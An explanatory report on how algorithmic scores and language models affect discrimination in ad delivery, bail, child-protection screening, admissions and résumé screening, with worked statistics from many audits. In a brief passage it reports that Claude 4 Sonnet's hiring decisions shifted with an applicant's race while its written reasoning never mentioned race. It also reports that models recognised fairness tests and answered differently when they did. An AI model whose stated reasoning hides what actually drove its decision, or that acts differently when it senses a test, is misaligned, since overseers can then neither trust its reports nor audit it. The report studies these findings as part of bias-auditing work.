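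Facebook earlier argued in US litigation that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It sought protection under Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them. When the federal housing department sued in 2019, Facebook also said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The experiments are evidence against both claims for the advertisements they tested. The advertisers chose neutral audiences, but delivery was skewed according to pictures that only software could detect. The skew persisted when the advertisers asked only for reach.

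Facebook says it tries to show people the advertisements most relevant to them, and this is the defence that the experiments rebut least well. Perhaps fewer women than men want to deliver pizza. Meta could test this by switching off its predictions, showing the Domino's and Instacart advertisements to a random sample of men and women, and comparing how many of each apply. If women applied equally often to both, the software's predictions would be wrong. If fewer women applied to Domino's, the predictions would be right on average, but a woman who wanted the job might still never see the advertisement because other women had not clicked on it.

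## Bail and child-protection scores: the person who decides after the model

The obvious way to test Meta's defence is to switch off its predictions for some people and see what changes. Researchers have run similar tests on scores for judges and social workers, supplying the score in some cases and withholding it in others. Unlike the predictions in Facebook's delivery software, these scores go to a person who makes the decision, so a gap between groups in the final decisions may come from the score, the person, or how the person uses the score.

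### Three quantities to keep apart

Without software, the lift company's recruiters would interview 30% of men and 18% of women. With it, they interview 30% and 21%. Suppose the software's shortlist contained 31% of the men and 25% of the women before the recruiters changed it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the scores (what the software would produce if recruiters always followed it) | 31% − 25% | 6 points |
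| Gap in the decisions made with the scores | 30% − 21% | 9 points |
| Difference the scores made to the gap in decisions | 9 − 12 | −3 points |

A critic of the recruiters could correctly say that they added three points to the software's gap, and the supplier could correctly say that the software removed three points from the recruiters' gap. The scores and the final decisions are usually on file, so anyone with access can calculate the gap in each. To measure the difference the scores made, researchers also need decisions on comparable cases in which nobody saw a score.

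### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky, court staff score each arrested person by adding up points for 12 yes-or-no facts, such as a pending case (seven points) or a prior misdemeanour conviction (two). McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges heard only the resulting risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, so they could leave jail without paying. About 90% of cases qualified. In the months before the law, judges had given this form of bail in only 32% of them.

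The scoring stayed the same, so the reform allows a test of the recommendation itself. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group:

effect = change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

Both groups were better off than before, but white defendants gained almost twice as much as Black defendants (17.5 percentage points versus 9.4).

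| White–Black gap in lenient bail | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| If judges had followed the recommendation in every case | 3.3 |
| In judges' decisions after the law | 9.3 |
| In judges' decisions before the law | 1.4 |

The gap grew by about 8 points, which is also what Albright estimates using the high-risk comparison group. White and Black defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but judges departed from it more often when the defendant was Black. Unequal recommendations therefore cannot explain the growth.

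Most of the difference was between judges rather than in how each judge treated Black and white defendants. Black people are fewer than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a handful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rural judge and a city judge each hear 1,000 cases, and that 50 of the rural defendants and 300 of the city ones are Black. Both at first give lenient bail to 30% of defendants of each race. After the law, the rural judge raises this to 50% and the city judge to 35%, still regardless of race. Across both courts, 44% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants now get lenient bail. This resembles the Berkeley admissions case, with courts in place of departments.

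When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller among judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges in racially mixed places may feel less protected. The evidence for this is thin, because the link with the share of Black defendants loses significance after accounting for whether a county is rural. Whatever the reason, a more accurate score would not close a gap that arises because some courts use the recommendation and others don't.

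The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation still increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. The racial estimates are not adjusted this way, so they describe the effect of the whole reform rather than the recommendation alone.

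Judges often overrode the tools' recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In Virginia, the median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders a risk tool recommended for diversion, and the overall diversion rate fell from 34% to 33% after the state adopted the tool. An audit of either tool's recommendations would have been a poor guide to what happened in court.

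### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Albright had to find a comparison group because the Kentucky law applied to every court at once. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead randomised whether the judge saw a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from this trial. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It separately scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the three scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

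The published counts give these figures:

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the assessment brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to the tool's. It hardly changed the share of defendants who had to pay, so it mainly affected which defendants those were. The judge still went against the tool in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

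Researchers can use the same design to measure the assessment's effect on a racial gap, by subtracting the gap among cases without the assessment from the gap among cases with it. But with a sample this size, even if half the defendants were Black, a trial could reliably detect only a change in the gap of roughly 11 percentage points or more. The Kentucky effect was about 8 points, so a trial like this could easily miss an effect that would matter across a state. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also point out that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. This limits the result because judges can differ considerably in how they respond to the same tool, as they did in Kentucky.

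The small overall effect is fairly typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on criminal courts and concludes that risk assessment aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Selective labels

To judge whether a score improves decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were mistakes. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug possession and other charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have returned to court if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is recorded only for people the decision-maker released. The public therefore can't see when a judge was too harsh, only when a judge was too lenient.

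Random assignment gets round part of the problem. Let d be the share of defendants who must pay cash bail, m the share who get a signature bond and then commit a crime, and r the share who would commit a crime if they all got signature bonds. The judge's mistakes of leniency are m. Among those who must pay, r − m would have committed a crime, so the judge required bail unnecessarily for d − (r − m). Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

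mistakes = 2m + d − r

Nobody knows r, but chance makes it the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the score. It therefore cancels out of the comparison:

difference in mistakes = 2 × (difference in m) + (difference in d)

Suppose that seeing the score reduces m from 15% to 14% and raises d from 25% to 26%. The judge then makes one fewer mistake per 100 defendants. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the rate of mistakes did not change. They also calculated limits on how the tool would have performed without a judge. They found that it would probably have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have committed a crime.

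By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang find in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Dane County result comes from a different tool, which recommended cash bail much more often than the judge required it. That alone would lead to more unnecessary bail. Neither result supports a general rule about whether people or software should make the final decision.

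### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Few courts would agree to randomise scores, but many assign cases to judges more or less by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use this near-random assignment to deal with selective labels in New York City. They wanted to compare release rates for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) if released.

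If a judge released almost everyone, and her cases were a fair sample, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge in New York is that lenient, but some come closer than others. For example, if the misconduct rate among released defendants were 27% for a judge who releases 70%, 30% for one who releases 80%, and 33% for one who releases 90%, extending the line would give 36% for a judge who releases everyone. Arnold and colleagues extended the line this way separately for each race, using 268 judges and nearly 600,000 cases, and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

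With those two figures, the comparison becomes possible. The released defendants who committed misconduct are on record, so for each race

release rate among those who would commit misconduct = share released who did ÷ share who would

and a similar division gives the release rate among those who would not. The final measure is the average of the white–Black differences in these two rates. It came to 4.2 percentage points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap in release rates. Adjusting for criminal history and type of charge reduced the 4.2 points by only 17%.

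In a second study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied the method to an algorithm they had trained on released defendants without using race. They set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

| White–Black gap in release rates | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
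| Defendants with the same potential for misconduct | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |

Following this algorithm would have produced a larger gap than the judges' decisions did at the same overall release rate. But no judge saw its recommendations, so the study can't show how they would have affected real decisions.

Extending a line beyond the data is risky. If the last few people whom even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the trend suggests, the estimated misconduct rates are too low. But the result for the algorithm stayed between 7.9 and 8.6 points when the researchers used different curves. A naive calculation that used only released defendants was just 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had a fairly small effect here.

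The meaning of the 7.9 points is more debatable. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 22.6% of white defendants would commit misconduct and also get a release recommendation from the algorithm. Dividing this by 34.6%, the total share who would commit misconduct, shows that the algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct. The equivalent figure for Black defendants is 49% (21.3% divided by 43.6%). Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the published figures imply release rates of about 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants. Most of the measured discrimination is therefore extra leniency toward white defendants who would miss court or face a new arrest.

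Some of that difference would arise even if every score were accurate. As in the COMPAS dispute, a single cut-off generally produces different error rates when groups have different base rates, and this measure averages differences in error rates. Arnold and colleagues include such effects because they want to measure disparate impact whatever its source. Their estimate is good evidence that the algorithm would treat people with the same outcome unequally, but weaker evidence that another equally accurate algorithm would treat them more equally.

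### The dispute over Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a family may be neglecting a child, the tool scores the risk, from 1 to 20, that the authorities will remove the child from home. Call screeners then decide whether to investigate. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate, but a supervisor can override it.

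Two studies of this tool reached conclusions that sound incompatible. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who found that workers reduced racial disparities by making decisions that were less unequal than the tool's recommendations. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool narrowed racial gaps.

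After Cheng's team published its study, the county sent the team a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and also gave the rates from before the tool was in use.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Gap in the original data |
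|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9.0 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20.0 points |

Cheng's team compares the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and finds that the workers' gap is 10.8 points smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. In the table, workers with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone and a slightly smaller gap than workers without it, so both teams can be right.

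The comparison with the tool alone assumes a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool labels high risk. That rule would lead to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, compared with the workers' 47%, so part of the tool's larger gap might come from the cut-off. The counts of children at each risk level can be used to test other cut-offs. If the county investigated only the children with the very highest scores, for whom investigation is the default, the gap would be 11.7 points. If it investigated everyone above low risk, the gap would be 13.9 points. Both gaps are well above the workers' 7.1 points, so the tool alone would still be more unequal under either cut-off.

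It is less clear that the workers were correcting the tool, because the gap in their decisions was about the same before they had it. They may largely have carried on as before. But there is some evidence that they did more than that. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research showing that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, and that screeners were less likely to follow the scores when a technical fault made some of them wrong.

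Correcting the data reversed whether the tool alone or workers using it were more accurate. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also warn that an investigation can affect whether the authorities remove a child, which is the outcome the tool predicts.

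The before-and-after study's comparison is more relevant to a county deciding whether to adopt a tool. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or by 3.1 points among reports with the same score. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, which was 48% of the earlier gap.

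Anything else that changed in 2016 and affected Black and white families differently could distort these estimates. The researchers checked that screening rates for the two groups had followed similar trends before the tool was introduced. For removals, they also used a comparison group of cases with allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that another change explains them.

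The size of the effect on investigations is still uncertain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool arrived. That figure comes from a simple comparison of children reported between 2015 and 2018, while the later study analyses reports from 2010 to 2020, so the results need not match. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the later study's three authors, also helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

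The reduction was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default recommendation applied. Suppose screeners used to investigate 80% of high-risk reports about Black children and 65% of those about white children. A default that raised both rates to 85% would close that gap, mainly by sending investigators to more white families. The tool could have this effect even though its scores are more unequal than the screeners' decisions. The racial gap in screening also varied less from worker to worker after the tool was introduced, which fits this explanation.

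In a trial in a Colorado county, Grimon and Mills gave social workers access to a similar score for a randomly chosen set of reported families. With the score, workers investigated about the same number of families, but children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, whom workers without the tool investigated at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. The researchers' simulations suggest that the workers' judgement also protected Hispanic and low-income children from extra investigations that following the score alone would have caused. The finding for Black children is tentative because they made up only 4% of the sample of 4,681, or roughly 190 children.

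### Which model's score the reviewer sees

These studies mostly compare using a tool with not using one. An organisation that already uses scores may want to know whether a different model would change its decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Deliberately showing reviewers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers used the fact that equally good models often disagree.

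They trained one model on a single year of past admissions decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. A virtual coin toss determined which score the admissions officers saw with each application. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the researchers compared those for whom officers saw the higher score with those for whom they saw the lower one.

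| Model that gave the higher score | Admitted when reviewers saw the lower score | Admitted when reviewers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one year | 4.20% | 4.48% |
| Trained on two years | 3.71% | 4.27% |

On average, the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so chance could explain the difference. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, although it should have if reviewers relied heavily on the score they saw.

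Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment shows that reviewers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

The evidence is weaker still for particular groups. Among applicants from under-represented minorities, the higher score raised admissions by an estimated 1.56 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The two-year model also scored these applicants about half a point higher than the one-year model did. The university could test whether the choice of model affects the racial gap by comparing the gap among applicants whose one-year score was displayed to the gap among those whose two-year score was displayed.

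A near-zero effect has at least two explanations. Reviewers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them while ignoring modest differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their experiment. They still treat the scores as consequential because applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted. But the models predict admission from applicants' records, so the same pattern would appear even if no reviewer had looked at a score.

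The experiment also can't detect a fault that the two models share. Suppose past admissions officers undervalued applicants from rural schools, and both models learned to score a strong rural applicant at 4 instead of 7. Reviewers would see a 4 whichever model's score they were shown. If that 4 led them to skim the application, the applicant would lose a place because of the score, but the comparison between the models would not change. Detecting this effect would require a group of applications reviewed without a score.

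The university presented its scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and experienced staff made every decision. Changing the model could make a much larger difference where people rely more on the software, as recruiters do when they follow biased recommendations.

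## Correspondence tests of language models that screen résumés

Recruitment software increasingly uses language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions about a document, to make recommendations about applicants. To find out whether a model treats applicants differently by race or sex, researchers have adopted the correspondence test, which economists developed to study human employers. They submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compare the responses.

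### Testing human employers

In the best-known correspondence test, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They picked first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not recognise as Black. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black name randomly assigned to one résumé in each pair.

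Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

Earlier researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that two people never match in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected how they behaved. Paper applications avoid both problems, but they measure only callbacks, not job offers or pay.

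*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger version of the test, with about 83,600 applications sent to 108 large companies. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio for Black names was therefore 0.92, compared with 0.67 in the 2004 study. The gaps in the two studies differ by only about one percentage point, and the ratio is higher mainly because these companies contacted a much larger share of applicants.

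Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that run the companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

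### The same test on fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) replaced the employer with a language model. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each one. The two applicants in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to call the applicant back. Each of 14 models judged all 24,024 pairs, seeing one applicant at a time.

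GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, called back white names 2.12 points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. The table shows seven of the 14 models, with positive gaps favouring white names.

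| Model | Released | Callback rate | Gap | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
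| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

The last two columns are all that an analyst needs to test whether a gap could be due to chance. When a model gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, it said yes to only one applicant, who had the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The gap is therefore

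(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

If the model had no preference between white and Black names, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With b and c for the two counts,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation for 185.6. For GPT-oss-120b the same formula gives 0.5, well within the range expected from chance. The test treats every pair as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements, and the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo stayed between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

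The results for sex follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the one at large US employers, which they put at 1.6 points. The original study of those employers reports a gap of 2.1 points, which is almost the same as the model's. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants and the model accepted 91%.

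The researchers suggest that the change came from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. On this view, developers first overcorrected a preference for white names and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because only one of the models dates from 2023, and the newer models also differ from it in size, maker and training text. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

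### A zero gap can hide unstable decisions

GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap, but its decisions depended substantially on the names. It gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total. These reversals were almost equally common in each direction, so they cancelled out in the average. Because the model accepted only 13% of applicants, nearly half of those it accepted under one name would have been rejected under the other.

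Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found something similar when they tested the same model with Indian surnames. Across four models, surnames associated with disadvantaged castes made no significant difference on average. But GPT-oss-120b scored one weakened résumé at 55 out of 100 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy", though the original résumé had scored 85 under both names. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results and also found large differences in the opposite direction.

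Some of these reversals may come from random variation in the models' answers rather than from the names. Gao and colleagues set each model to choose its most likely answer every time and treated the results as repeatable. Models can still give different answers to the same question under this setting, so Roy and colleagues scored each résumé 20 times. An auditor can estimate this noise by submitting the same résumé under the same name twice. Submitting it under two different white names would show how much of the remaining variation comes from individual names rather than race.

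### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have reached conflicting conclusions. Gaebler and co-authors (2024) found that models favoured women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that An and co-authors (2025) tested leading models on more than 360,000 résumés and found lower scores for Black men but higher scores for Black women. Opposite effects like these could make two accurate studies seem to disagree. If a Black man's name lowers a score by one point and a Black woman's name raises it by one, an audit that combines the sexes will find no effect of race.

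The studies also use different models, résumés, names and questions, so comparing their main findings cannot show which of these affects the results. Experiments that change one at a time are more informative.

The size of a measured racial gap can depend on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with short, simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added information a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

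Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page, the most obvious explanation for the gap, made little difference. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but also instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. This sensitivity to the prompt may help explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps, since their prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date.

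Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only this reasoning, without swapping the names, would have missed the bias.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small models two versions of the same job advertisements. One version welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite employers has linked to exclusion. They stated each candidate's race instead of signalling it with a name. In one experiment, the model acted as a recruiter and rated how well the job suited the candidate. In another, it acted as the candidate and rated its own interest in the job.

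| Role and wording | Black candidate | White candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive | 8.45 | 7.16 | +1.29 |
| Recruiter, "cultural fit" | 6.25 | 6.16 | +0.09 |
| Job seeker, inclusive | 8.48 | 8.11 | +0.37 |
| Job seeker, "cultural fit" | 6.88 | 7.42 | −0.54 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the "cultural fit" wording penalises candidates who are not white, because Black candidates' recruiter scores fell by 2.20 points and white candidates' by only 1.00. But the wording only removed an advantage for Black candidates, leaving the two groups with almost equal recruiter scores. Whether this counts as a penalty depends on which wording is the baseline. The order did reverse in the job-seeker experiment, where the models rated a Black candidate's interest lower than a white candidate's.

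A model may answer yes or no, score a résumé, or rank several candidates. Roy and colleagues compared these forms of answer by removing qualifications that a job required. When they removed two, Nemotron-3-Ultra's average score fell for 13 of the 14 jobs, but its rate of yes answers did not fall for any. A yes-or-no test that cannot detect two missing qualifications could easily fail to detect the effect of a name.

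The same effect on scores can also produce callback gaps of very different sizes. Suppose a Black name adds two points to a score out of 100, and the cut-off is 70. The name changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise have scored 68 or 69. If 1% of applicants fall in that range, the callback gap is 1 percentage point. If 10% do, the gap is 10 percentage points.

Rankings introduce another problem, because the order in which candidates are listed affects the result. In hiring, lending and medical triage tasks, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models favoured the candidate listed first by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. Roy and colleagues found the reverse with other models, which picked the stronger résumé more often when it came last. An auditor who always lists the white name first would therefore mistake an effect of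 position for an effect of race.

**The choice of names.** Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. They found significant differences in only one of their four models, Nemotron-3-Ultra. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This difference could not have appeared in a study limited to Black and white names.

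### A more controlled audit

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the answer, a rating or a ranking, could explain the conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority claimants when rating them individually but ranked some of them lower when comparing claimants side by side. Their audit looked for the same reversal in five current models. It paired each of 12 job applications with the same 40 names, so no group had better applications than another.

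The reversal did not appear. The gap in callbacks between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Ratings favoured Black names by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. For hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place.

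These results are more convincing than a simple failure to find a gap, because the researchers also checked what their method could detect. They added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute. The audit is also limited by having only 12 applications per field, so few may have been close to the line between yes and no, where a name could change the answer.

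When four résumés shown side by side differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked the purpose of either request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. To get a meaningful ranking, the researchers had to mix résumés of different quality and rotate the names among them.

They also nearly produced a false finding. In a smaller experiment with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names because the rule for assigning names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. This is the same problem as in the Berkeley case, with weaker applications in place of more selective departments, and it occurred even though the experiment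 was designed to prevent it.

### What swapping a name leaves out

A correspondence test isolates the direct effect of the name, because everything else in the application is the same. By design, it does not measure disparities in decisions that arise from differences in schooling, work history or the way people describe themselves.

Suppose the lift company considers equally skilled Black and white candidates. Past employers gave the title "technician" to 90% of the white candidates but only 50% of the Black candidates, and called the rest "assistant", though they all did the same work. The company's model selects 40% of people titled "technician" and 20% of those titled "assistant". It also selects people with Black names 2 percentage points less often, whatever their title.

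| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total, among equally skilled people | 38% − 28% | 10 points |
| Direct effect of the name | Same résumé, different name | 2 points |
| Carried by job titles | 10 − 2 | 8 points |

A correspondence test would detect the 2 points but not the other 8, and removing names from applications would leave those 8 in place. Bohren, Hull and Imas call this larger part systemic discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of equally qualified people that arises because their records differ, often as a result of discrimination elsewhere. Kline and colleagues use the same phrase in the EEOC's sense, for a pattern of widespread discrimination in a company or industry. Their experiment measures the direct effect of names across many workplaces, so it could detect systemic discrimination in the EEOC's sense but not in the sense used by Bohren, Hull and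 Imas.

To measure the larger part, an auditor needs real applicants' records and a way to identify equally qualified people without relying on those records. Fictitious résumés cannot be used for this measurement because the researcher decides what each group's work history looks like.

Correspondence tests can still examine signals other than names. Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models tested favoured the applicants from the historically Black institutions, a disparity that anonymous applications would not prevent.

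A college's name also indicates its prestige and region, so the preference might not have been about race. To investigate, Karvonen and Marks examined the long lists of numbers that the models use internally to represent text. They found the pattern in those numbers that distinguished Black from white applicants in a separate set of examples, and neutralised it. The gap between the colleges shrank to a low level, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. The evidence is not conclusive, since the pattern could also carry information that is only correlated with race.

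### Race or class?

Employers may associate the name Lakisha with a poorer family as well as with being Black, so a test that swaps Lakisha for Emily could change both impressions. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by using birth records to find the average education of mothers who had chosen each name, and they found little relationship between mothers' education and callbacks. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex, which also suggests that employers responded mainly to race and sex.

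These checks concern human employers, and a model may have learned different associations. Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one pair of first and last names hardly changed their results, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class. Also, only some Black applicants have distinctive names. A recruiter who learns only at the interview that Michael Johnson is Black might treat him differently from an applicant with a distinctive name.

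This affects what to call the cause, but not the finding that a name changed a decision. Because the test measures responses to a signal of race, it avoids much of the dispute about whether anyone can imagine a person's race being different.

### The résumé's quality can change the sign

Heckman and Siegelman's criticism has a second part, which applies to paper applications too. An employer cannot see everything that matters on a résumé, such as reliability. Suppose an employer believes that two groups are equally reliable on average, but that one group varies more. It calls an applicant back if the résumé's quality plus a guess about the unseen qualities exceeds a fixed standard. The callback rate is then

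1 − Φ((c − x) / σ)

where x is the quality of the résumé, c is the standard, σ is how much the group varies in unseen qualities, and Φ gives the share of a normal bell curve below a value.

| Résumé | Less varied group (σ = 1) | More varied group (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the standard | 16% | 25% |
| One unit above the standard | 84% | 75% |

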